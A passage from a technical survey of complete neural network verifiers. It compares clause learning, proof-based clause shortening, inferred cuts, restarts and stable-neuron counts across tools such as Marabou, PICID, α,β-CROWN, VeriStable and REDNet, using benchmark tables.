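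Ehlers reports that elastic filtering made the clauses much shorter but gives no measurements. In one difficult test, Planet had to determine whether changing pixels by up to 12% could turn a handwritten 3 into a 4. It learned long clauses and timed out after four hours, whereas with a limit of 8% it finished in under two minutes. Ehlers also doesn't test Planet with clause learning switched off. When given Planet's linear approximation of the network, Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet on most of 500 queries about vehicle collisions. The approximation may therefore have mattered more than the clauses, although Gurobi is also much more optimised than the linear solver inside Planet.

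### Reading a clause from a proof

Marabou's certificates make it possible to shorten clauses without solving more linear programs. When a branch fails, the certificate lists multipliers that combine equations and bounds into a contradiction. The phases those bounds depend on are enough to make the branch fail, so the clause needs only those phases. *PICID* describes a verifier that extracts them and passes the resulting clause to CaDiCaL, a SAT solver that runs alongside Marabou.

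In the example, p gives x1 ≥ 0 and q gives x2 ≥ 0, so r = x1 + x2 + 0.5 is at least 0.5. This contradicts the bound r ≤ 0, which comes from the assumption about r. The calculation does not use neuron m, so the clause omits it.

Some bounds in a proof come from ReLU rules instead of splits, and each of these has its own proof. PICID traces these bounds back recursively until only the query's own bounds and the assumed phases remain. Marabou numbers learned bounds in the order it learns them, and each bound's proof may use only earlier bounds, which prevents circular reasoning.

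PICID also drops learned bounds that a proof can do without, using a method from *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*. Suppose r is instead a neuron in the next layer,

r = x1 + x2 + 0.5 − 0.2·ReLU(s)

where s is a fourth input, x4. Suppose the branch also assumes that a neuron t = x4 + 0.5 is inactive. Then x4 is at most −0.5, so Marabou learns that ReLU(s) is 0 and again finds r ≥ 0.5. A direct trace would add "t active" to the clause.

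But the contradiction has a margin of 0.5, and the learned bound on ReLU(s) contributes only 0.2 of it. With the original bound, ReLU(s) ≤ 1, r is still at least 0.3. The method therefore discards the learned bound, which removes t from the clause. The branch assumed five phases, but the resulting clause has only three parts, so it rules out four times as many configurations as a five-part clause would.

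When a proof uses several learned bounds, the method sorts them by contribution and discards the smallest first, as long as the total contribution of the discarded bounds stays below the margin. This removes as many bounds as possible from that proof. The pseudocode also lets the total equal the margin, which is fine in the proof of a bound but would invalidate the proof of a contradiction. A different list of multipliers might allow a shorter clause, and the paper leaves the search for such a list to future work.

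PICID's pseudocode applies this step only to learned bounds. If the branch had directly assumed that s is inactive, the bound ReLU(s) ≤ 0 would have come from a split. PICID would then have added "s active" to the clause without checking the margin, whereas elastic filtering could have left "s active" out.

The same analysis explains phases that Marabou deduces without a split. When CaDiCaL needs the reason for such a phase, PICID gives it a clause made from the assumptions in the phase's proof.

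### What the proof analysis achieves

The proof minimization paper is about making certificates smaller, and it suggests clause learning as a later application. On ACAS Xu, the average certificate had 302,021 proofs of learned bounds and failed branches. Most of the reduction came from tracing which bounds the proofs needed, which left 59,231. Discarding bounds within the margin left 52,890. Across six benchmarks, the two steps together removed 37% to 82% of the proofs.

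On ACAS Xu, verification took 11% longer with both steps, but checking a certificate took 7.8 seconds instead of 66.4. The smaller certificates also saved memory. Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 queries without the analysis and on 11 with both steps, and it proved 104 unsatisfiable instead of 82.

PICID then used the analysis to learn clauses. The next table compares PICID with a version of Marabou that writes certificates in the same format. The times are averages over the unsatisfiable queries that every configuration solved.

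| Benchmark | Queries | Proved unsatisfiable, Marabou | Proved unsatisfiable, PICID | Time, Marabou (s) | Time, PICID (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 82 | 95 | 522 | 226 |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 20 | 7 | 8 | 174 | 64 |
| SafeNLP (text classifiers) | 1,080 | 202 | 246 | 94 | 19 |
| MNIST | 540 | 165 | 209 | 343 | 75 |

PICID was 2.3 to 5 times faster on these queries. For satisfiable queries, the number solved rose from 578 to 620 on SafeNLP but fell from 36 to 25 on MNIST. Mixed results are plausible here because a search that ends at a counterexample may stop before its clauses have saved more time than was spent on them.

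The experiment does not isolate the effect of the clauses, because PICID also changes the branching rule. It combines Marabou's rule with VSIDS, a SAT heuristic that favours variables in recent conflict clauses. The paper does not report clause lengths, so it is unclear how much the analysis shortened them.

NeuralSAT, which uses faster bounding methods but produces less detailed proofs, proved 135 of the ACAS Xu queries unsatisfiable. PICID proved 95 on one core and 110 on 16 cores.

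Learned clauses also make rounding errors more dangerous, since a wrong clause can make the solver miss a counterexample anywhere in the remaining search. On one Cersyve query, PICID reported that no counterexample existed, although Marabou had found one. The certificate did mark the steps that PICID could not prove.

### Turning failed branches into linear constraints

A SAT solver can use a clause only when enough of its phases are known. A linear constraint can help earlier, because it also applies to neurons that the verifier has not split. α,β-CROWN includes a method based on this idea, BICCOS (Branch-and-bound Inferred Cuts with Constraint Strengthening).

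BICCOS uses the same δ variables as the MILP encoding. For each failed branch, it adds the δ variables of the neurons assumed active and subtracts those of the neurons assumed inactive. The result can be at most the number of neurons assumed active, minus 1. The clause for p, q and r becomes

δ_p + δ_q − δ_r ≤ 1

The forbidden combination would make the left side 2. The constraint also rules out fractional values such as δ_p = δ_q = 0.9 and δ_r = 0.1, which can tighten the bounds before the verifier splits on any of the three neurons. Venus's dependency cuts have the same form, but Venus derives them from tests on weights and bounds instead of failed branches.

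α,β-CROWN could already use linear constraints when computing bounds on a graphics processor, but not when a split had fixed some of the δ variables in them. Zhou and colleagues extended the calculation to handle this case, so all branches can share one set of constraints.

To shorten a constraint, BICCOS removes some of the splits and checks whether the branch still fails:

1. Score each split by how much it improved the bound on the output when the verifier made it.
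2. Keep every split with a positive multiplier in the final bound calculation, since it contributed to the result. Of the others, drop a set percentage with the lowest scores.
3. Recompute the bound with the remaining splits. If the branch still fails, add the shorter constraint and repeat. Otherwise, stop.

The verifier also combines some pairs of constraints. For example, δ_p + δ_q ≤ 1 and δ_p − δ_q ≤ 0 together make p inactive, because an active p would require q to be both active and inactive.

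BICCOS searches the tree level by level because branches near the root involve fewer splits. It can also begin with several shallow trees that split on different neurons. A constraint from one tree is valid in all the others and can be useful there even if it hasn't been shortened. After a short time, the verifier keeps only the tree it has expanded most often.

### The BICCOS ablation

The following table gives the percentage of queries verified. "Solver cuts" are general-purpose constraints from a MILP solver. The automatic version uses solver cuts, several trees, both or neither, depending on the network and the query. The last column is an upper limit on the percentage any verifier could verify.

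| Benchmark | No cuts | Solver cuts | BICCOS | BICCOS, several trees | BICCOS, automatic | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (2024) | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet (2024) | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

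BICCOS beat the version without cuts on every benchmark listed. On the two largest, the MILP solver contributed no cuts, while BICCOS raised the number of verified queries from 119 to 125 and from 135 to 140. On oval22, solver cuts helped more than BICCOS alone, and the automatic version, which can combine the two, did best.

The evidence for using several trees is weaker. Adding them alone raised the result on CNN-B-Adv from 52.0% to 52.5%. Zhou and colleagues write that using several trees significantly improves performance, but the 54.5% they cite for CNN-B-Adv comes from the automatic version. Across the ten benchmarks in the ablation, several trees did better than the basic version on two, worse on four and the same on four.

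Every BICCOS version in the ablation shortened its constraints, so the table does not measure the benefit of shortening. The argument for shortening is that full-length constraints cannot help in the tree that produced them.

Relatively few constraints can shrink a search. On CIFAR-10 with the CNN-A-Adv network, BICCOS generated an average of 169 constraints for each hard query, and the average number of branches fell from 63,810 to 18,614. On CNN-A-Mix-4, the average number of branches rose from 1,566 to 26,609, possibly because BICCOS verified more queries there and the additional ones needed long searches. Shortening took a total of 3 to 20 seconds on hard queries, and the shallow trees took 2 to 10 seconds, so neither is worthwhile on queries the verifier settles almost immediately.

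Zhou and colleagues also gave BICCOS's constraints to a MILP solver and compared this setup with Venus2, which uses the same solver. The setup with BICCOS's constraints was faster on all four benchmarks, even though it worked on a single MILP without Venus2's preliminary branching. This suggests that constraints from failed branches can be stronger than those from pairwise tests.

### Restarts and neurons that become stable

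VeriStable also uses implications from several phases, but it finds many of them before a branch fails. If a neuron becomes stable in a branch, the phases assumed in that branch together imply the neuron's phase.

To find such neurons, VeriStable first computes quick bounds, then selects up to 64 undecided neurons with a bound close to 0, since these are the most likely to become stable. It tightens their bounds with a MILP based on the phases assumed so far. For each neuron, it starts with the bound closer to 0 and skips the other if the first fixes the phase. VeriStable can advance up to 4,000 branches together.

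The verifier learns a conflict clause from each failed branch. If the search grows too large, the verifier restarts, discarding the tree but keeping the clauses, and splits on neurons in a different order. Clauses that were useless in the old tree can therefore rule out branches in the new one.

Duong and colleagues tested these techniques on 51 difficult MNIST queries, with a limit of 900 seconds each. The baseline was NeuralSAT, on which they built VeriStable.

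| Version | Queries solved | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 |
| Stable neurons | 6 | 833 |
| Parallel search | 14 | 713 |
| Parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 |
| Parallel search and stable neurons | 38 | 431 |
| All three | 48 | 330 |

Looking for stable neurons solved only two more queries on its own but 24 more when combined with parallel search. Duong and colleagues explain that fixing phases makes the search tree narrower, so a parallel search can cover more of it at once. The method found most of its stable neurons early in the search, when fixing each one removes the most branches.

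Restarts solved another ten queries, but it is unclear how much the clauses contributed, because a restart also gives the verifier a chance to choose better splits. Testing restarts without keeping the clauses would have separated the two effects.

VeriStable solved 48 of these queries and α,β-CROWN solved 40, but the selection favoured VeriStable because Duong and colleagues had removed every query that α,β-CROWN or another verifier, MN-BaB, could solve within 200 seconds. Over all six benchmarks, including easier ones from the 2022 competition, VeriStable proved 440 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 432, a proportionally smaller gap.

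### Reusing clauses in another query

Many applications run a series of similar queries on one network, and each query starts a new search tree. Even a full-length clause from an earlier query may be useful in the new tree if it is still valid.

Like a dependency, a longer clause stays valid for any stricter query on the same network, as *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* proves. Every counterexample to the stricter query is also a counterexample to the original one, so it cannot have the combination of phases that the clause rules out. Enlarging the input region can make the clause false.

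One application is finding how far an image can change before the network classifies it differently. The verifier uses binary search on the radius of the allowed change, trying a smaller radius after it finds a counterexample and a larger one after it proves that none exists. A query can reuse clauses only from earlier queries with a larger radius. Those queries all found counterexamples, so they may have stopped before learning many clauses.

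The paper tested this on 1,000 MNIST images and a network with two layers of 256 neurons. A second test used 491 queries from the training of a safety certificate for spacecraft docking. When one of those queries timed out, the verifier halved the input region along its widest dimension, and each half inherited all the clauses learned so far. The figures in the table are averages per task.

| Task | Conflicts recorded | Branches pruned or phases implied | Time without reuse (s) | Time with reuse (s) | Speedup |
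|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius | 107.4 | 8.2 | 315.6 | 233.5 | 1.35× |
| Input splitting | 7.9 | 1.7 | 84.1 | 43.9 | 1.92× |

Reuse also increased the number of radii found within the time limit from 160 to 185, and the number of docking queries solved from 489 to all 491.

The clauses rarely had an effect, only about once for every 13 recorded in the radius task. Their length may be one reason, since the method forms each clause from the phases assumed on the failed branch. But a single pruning near the root can eliminate a large part of the search, so the count is a poor measure of the time saved. Input splitting may have gained more because both halves of a region can use every clause from the query that timed out.

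A third task was to find a small set of pixels that is enough to determine how a network classifies a traffic sign. Only 70 of the 1,000 images produced any clauses to reuse. For those, the verifier recorded 92.1 conflicts on average, which led to 2.3 prunings or implied phases. Reusing clauses reduced the average set only from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, although after about 20 seconds the version with reuse tended to reach small sets sooner.

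## How many unstable neurons the deductions remove

A verifier can fix a neuron's phase at three stages. Before the search, bounds over the input region prove some neurons stable. Probing and dependencies can then fix others for the whole query, and the rest become fixed only inside branches. Published counts cover the first stage fairly well, but for the other two, the main papers mostly report running times and solved queries.

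### Neurons that are stable before the search

The most useful counts come from the REDNet experiments of Zhong and colleagues, who removed the neurons that CROWN proved stable. The twelve networks classify handwritten digits (names starting with M) or small colour photographs (names starting with C). In each query, the verifier checks whether small changes to one image's pixels can change its classification. The table gives averages over about 30 queries per network, and its last column shows how much faster α,β-CROWN ran on the reduced network.

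| Network | ReLU layers | Trained for robustness | ReLUs | ReLUs left | Share left | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M_256x6 | 6 | No | 1,536 | 992 | 65% | 1.12× |
| C_Resnet4b | 10 | No | 14,436 | 7,607 | 53% | 1.27× |
| C_ResnetA | 8 | No | 11,364 | 4,655 | 41% | 1.34× |
| C_ResnetB | 8 | No | 11,364 | 4,426 | 39% | 1.37× |
| M_ConvMed | 3 | No | 5,704 | 2,211 | 39% | 1.20× |
| C_8_255Simp | 3 | No | 16,634 | 2,168 | 13% | 1.14× |
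| C_ConvBig | 6 | Yes | 62,464 | 6,495 | 10% | 1.35× |
| M_SkipNet | 6 | Yes | 71,650 | 7,019 | 9.8% | 1.73× |
| C_WideKW | 3 | No | 6,244 | 567 | 9.1% | 1.14× |
| M_ConvBig | 6 | Yes | 48,064 | 3,251 | 6.8% | 1.66× |
| C_100_Med | 10 | Yes | 55,460 | 2,395 | 4.3% | 2.46× |
| C_100_Large | 10 | Yes | 286,820 | 7,207 | 2.5% | 2.52× |

The last two networks contribute half of the average reduction of 10.6 times. The median is about 8.6 times. Results also vary between queries. The largest reduction is 95 times, and 10% of queries have a reduction of more than 20 times.

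### Why the counts overstate the unstable neurons

The ReLUs left after the reduction include the always-active neurons that REDNet builds to replace the ones it removes. When the example network's inputs ranged over [0.5, 1], three ReLUs remained but only one, d, was unstable.

This overcounting grows with network depth because REDNet works backwards and gives each layer up to one new neuron for every neuron in the already reduced next layer. An unstable neuron in the sixth layer can add a new neuron to each of the five layers before it, so the total can include it up to six times. Each of the ten outputs can also add one neuron per layer.

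For M_256x6, this means the average number of neurons CROWN left undecided could be from about 155 to 992, or 10% to 65% of the network. The minimum is unlikely because it requires all 155 undecided neurons to be in the last layer and every earlier layer to be stable. The maximum would average about 165 undecided neurons in each of the six layers. The same calculation for C_WideKW, which has only three layers, gives a range of 179 to 567, or 3% to 9%.

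By contrast, the choice of queries probably lowers the counts of unstable neurons. Zhong and colleagues left out queries with known counterexamples because they wanted to speed up difficult proofs. Larger perturbations are more likely to produce counterexamples and also make more neurons unstable.

Zhou and colleagues give a more recent and higher figure in *Clip-and-Verify*. They mention a network with layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, in which 800 to 1,600 neurons, or 13% to 26%, are unstable. It has 6,244 neurons in total, as does C_WideKW. If the two networks are the same, different images or larger perturbations might explain the difference.

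### What tighter bounds add

Zhong and colleagues repeated the reduction with α-CROWN, which tightens CROWN's bounds by optimising the slopes of its linear approximations. On M_256x6, the average number of ReLUs left fell from 992 to 901, or 9%. On the ten other networks where α-CROWN ran, the decrease was at most about 3%. The reduction took 6 to 22 times as long, and α-CROWN ran out of memory on C_100_Large.

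The extra time is still small compared with a long search. On M_256x6, the reduction took 3.1 seconds with α-CROWN instead of 0.14, while verifying a query took about 90 seconds. Even a modest number of additional stable neurons could shorten the search by more than the added three seconds, but Zhong and colleagues used CROWN for all the verification runs, so they did not test this.

Some of the remaining neurons may be stable despite the small difference between the methods, because both methods approximate each ReLU separately and may miss the same stable neurons. Running the network on sampled inputs takes little compute and can confirm that a neuron is unstable, since any neuron whose pre-activation changes sign between inputs must be.

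### Radius and depth

In the example network, the size of the region affects stability. Suppose the region is a square centred on (0.5, 0.5) whose radius is the largest change allowed in each input.

| Radius | Undecided with interval arithmetic | Actually unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | None |
| 0.2 | d, f | d |
| 0.4 | d, e, f | d, e |
| 0.6 | c, d, e, f | c, d, e, f |

A larger radius makes more neurons unstable and loosens the bounds. At radius 0.2, f is at least 0.3, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.1. At radius 0.1, interval arithmetic fixes the phases of all six neurons.

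Zhong and colleagues also remark that smaller perturbations allow more reduction. The method also matters. An earlier technique, which only approximated the original network, reduced C_ConvBig to 25% of its size with a perturbation radius of 0.001. REDNet reduced the same network to about 10% with a radius nearly eight times as large.

Bounds can loosen over more layers in a deeper network, but depth alone does not determine the share of unstable neurons. C_Resnet4b, C_100_Med and C_100_Large all have ten ReLU layers, and the shares left after reduction were 53%, 4.3% and 2.5%, respectively.

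### Training for stability

The five networks trained for robustness all had about 10% or less of their ReLUs left. Among the other seven, the share ranged from 9% to 65%. The five robust networks were also the five largest, and the radii differed between benchmarks, so the difference may not be due to the training. A fair test would train the same architecture with and without robustness training and use the same images and radii for both.

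Some training methods directly aim to make neurons stable. According to Duong and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues did this in 2019 by adding a term to the training objective, and later work replaced some ReLUs with linear functions or pruned the network. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) presents a method that encourages each neuron to keep the same phase for nearby inputs, which reduces the number of unstable neurons and tightens the bounds. In tests on three image datasets, the resulting networks remained easy to verify at larger radii, while networks trained with other methods did not.

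Such training can help a developer who is free to choose the network, but not someone who has to verify an existing one. A lower count of unstable neurons after training doesn't measure how good the verifier's deductions are.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes how Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's Relusplitter turns old benchmarks into harder ones by making their networks less stable without changing what they compute. The original queries came from four benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, and the competition allowed three times as long for the altered versions.

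To see how this is possible, take neuron a, which is always active on the square. Its output, x1 + x2 + 3, can also be written as

ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2) + 3

This replaces one stable neuron with two unstable ones, which raises the number of configurations from 16 to 64 although the network computes the same function. The new neurons always have opposite phases, except where both pre-activations are 0, so a dependency between them could reduce the number to 32. But Venus's strict same-layer test would not detect it.

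The number of unstable neurons therefore depends partly on how the network represents its function, so two benchmarks can check the same property of the same function and have very different counts.

### How much the reduction speeds up verification

REDNet made α,β-CROWN 1.52 times faster on average. Of the 359 queries, 24 timed out after 300 seconds on the original networks and 13 on the reduced ones. Speedups were generally larger for networks that shrank more, ranging from 1.12 times on M_256x6, which shrank 1.55-fold, to 2.52 times on C_100_Large, which shrank about 40-fold.

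The size of the original network seems to matter too. C_WideKW shrank 11-fold but gained only 14%, while C_ResnetA shrank 2.4-fold and gained 34%. C_WideKW was already fairly small, so there was less computation to save. On networks with more than 40,000 ReLUs, the average speedup was 1.94 times.

REDNet mainly reduces the computation in each branch, so these speedups do not measure the benefit of having fewer configurations to search. α,β-CROWN already avoids splitting on stable neurons in the original network because it splits only on neurons that its own bounds leave undecided. Measuring the benefit of knowing the phases would require a comparison with a verifier that also splits on stable neurons, which nobody would use in practice.

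The choice of verifier can matter more than the choice of network. On C_WideKW, α,β-CROWN gained 14% in speed, while PRIMA became more than five times faster. On C_ConvBig, PRIMA's average time rose from 228 to 282 seconds, but it verified 14 queries instead of 5. PRIMA rules out the incorrect classes one at a time and stops at the first failure, so with the reduced network it often ruled out more classes before stopping.

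### Using fewer 0/1 variables than unstable neurons

A MILP normally needs one δ variable per unstable neuron, but *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) uses fewer for the last hidden layer without fixing any phases.

The method writes ReLU(z) as (z + |z|)/2 and uses the direction of the optimisation. In the example network, suppose a verifier minimises y = ReLU(e) + ReLU(f). It can replace ReLU(e) with a variable v that satisfies v ≥ 0 and v ≥ e. Minimising y pushes v down to max(0, e), which equals ReLU(e), so e needs no δ. The same is true of f. If the verifier maximises y, the constraints allow v to exceed ReLU(e), so both neurons need a δ.

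By contrast, a neuron with a negative weight to the output needs a δ only when the verifier minimises the output. Computing both a lower and an upper bound on the output therefore takes half as many δ variables in total for this layer. For a query that needs only one bound, the saving ranges from none of the δ variables to all of them. The query y ≥ 3 saves none because it requires an upper bound on y.

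Xu and colleagues also prove that no such reduction is possible in earlier layers unless P = NP. This result must be about networks in general, because two neurons that always have the same phase in a particular network can share a δ in any layer.

In a test on 100 images with a digit classifier of five 50-neuron layers, the new encoding cut timeouts from 19 to 17. The average time for queries that finished fell from 254.9 to 199.7 seconds. A verifier can thus run faster and use fewer binary variables in its MILP without reducing the number of unstable neurons.

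### Neurons fixed by probing and dependencies

Wu and colleagues recorded the average share of ReLUs that probing fixed, but that share depends on the time limit for each probe as much as on the network.

The Venus and Venus2 papers report times and solved queries, but not how many neurons the dependencies fixed. The closest figure is in the Venus2 ablation by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, which apparently gives the number of queries on which dependency-based branching began. This was 2 of 25 queries for the two-layer network, 23 of 25 for the four-layer one and 24 of 25 for the six-layer one.

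Running times are not enough to infer how many unstable neurons the deductions remove, because fixing a few well-chosen neurons can make a MILP much easier, while fixing hundreds of others may make little difference. Venus2 used a branching depth of seven on the six-layer network, which has 1,536 ReLUs. Seven splits fix seven phases directly, but they could fix five or 500 more through dependencies.

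The ACAS Xu networks would be a good place to test whether dependency analysis has an effect, because Lahav and Katz could remove only 4.2% of their neurons as stable over the full input domain, which leaves nearly all of them for later deductions. Individual queries often cover smaller regions, where more neurons may be stable. Venus's ACAS Xu runs didn't use dependency analysis, so they can't show its effect.

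### Neurons fixed inside branches

Reluplex often had to split on roughly 10% of the ReLUs, which is the clearest figure for this stage and one of the oldest. In an ACAS Xu network, that means about 30 splits and up to 270 deduced phases, or as many as nine per split.

Duong and colleagues plotted the share of neurons that VeriStable fixed during its searches on difficult MNIST queries. The mean was low and the variance was high. The mean was low partly because VeriStable tightens at most 64 neurons per round. These networks have between about 700 and 5,100 neurons, so one round can directly fix at most about 9% of the neurons in the smallest network and 1% in the largest.

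VeriStable's count also combines neurons fixed for different reasons. In the paper's worked example, VeriStable fixes one neuron before making any splits, because the first, faster bounds had not shown that it was stable. VeriStable builds its MILP from both the network and the property, so some phases may depend on the query and not on the branch.

Many fast verifiers miss phases that become fixed in a branch. According to Zhou and colleagues, existing implementations compute the bounds on hidden neurons once at the start and then concentrate on improving the output bounds. Hidden neurons can then remain undecided even where the assumed phases determine them. This weakens one explanation for the decline of dependency analysis, namely that recomputing bounds in each branch finds the same phases anyway. Recomputation finds them only if the verifier also updates the hidden layers' bounds.

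Those updates used to be too slow. Zhou and colleagues estimate that propagating all the bounds again can take 10 seconds per branch for the network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons. Reusing the existing linear bounds on a smaller input box takes 0.3 seconds.

On ACAS Xu, where the verifier splits the input region instead of the neurons' phases, tighter hidden bounds made the search much smaller:

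| Version | Subproblems | Time (s) | Queries verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 7,154,387 | 281 | 138 |
| Relaxed clipping | 3,124,100 | 151 | 139 |
| Complete clipping | 1,533,068 | 169 | 139 |

Complete clipping removed 79% of the subproblems, but it was slightly slower than relaxed clipping because each subproblem took longer. On another benchmark, nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but increased the total time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds.

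A smaller search also doesn't measure how many phases the new bounds fixed, because tighter bounds can close a branch just by improving the linear approximation of neurons that are still undecided.

### Attributing each fixed phase to its cause

An experiment could separate these effects by recording why each phase became fixed. It would use one verifier and one set of queries, and proceed as follows:

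1. Compute fast bounds over the input region, without the output condition, and record which neurons they prove stable.
2. Apply tighter bounds to the remaining neurons and run the network on sampled inputs. The bounds identify stable neurons that the first step missed, and the samples identify neurons that are definitely unstable.
3. Add the output condition and propagate bounds again. Then probe the undecided neurons with a set time limit, and record the phases that each method fixes.
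4. During the search, record whether each new phase comes from a split, new bounds, a stored dependency or a longer clause, along with the number of splits made so far.
5. At a sample of the branches, repeat the deductions with one of these sources switched off. Any phase that is no longer fixed depended on that source.

The last step matters because several sources can fix the same phase, and a simple log counts the phase under whichever source runs first. Suppose the search on the example network assumes that d is active, and the verifier has stored the dependencies from d to c, e and f.

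| Neuron | Phase in this branch | What can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| a | Active | Bounds over the whole square |
| b | Inactive | Bounds over the whole square |
| d | Active | The split |
| c | Active | New bounds or a dependency |
| e | Active | New bounds or a dependency |
| f | Active | A dependency only |

Dependencies are credited with fixing three phases if the verifier checks them first, but only one if it propagates intervals first. Disabling dependency checks and interval propagation in turn shows that only f needed a dependency. Bounds tight enough to show that f is active would remove even this contribution, so the result must always be reported with the bounding method.

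The number of splits matters because a phase fixed early in the search rules out more configurations than one fixed later. Ten thousand phases fixed deep in the tree could rule out fewer configurations than one fixed at the top.

To link the counts to running time, the experiment would also need to replay the same sequence of splits with and without the dependencies. Otherwise a change in the branching order could account for the whole difference, as it could in Venus2, which uses dependencies both to choose splits and to fix phases. Logging the counts should not be difficult, since the experiments on reusing learned clauses between queries already counted how often those clauses pruned a branch or implied a phase.
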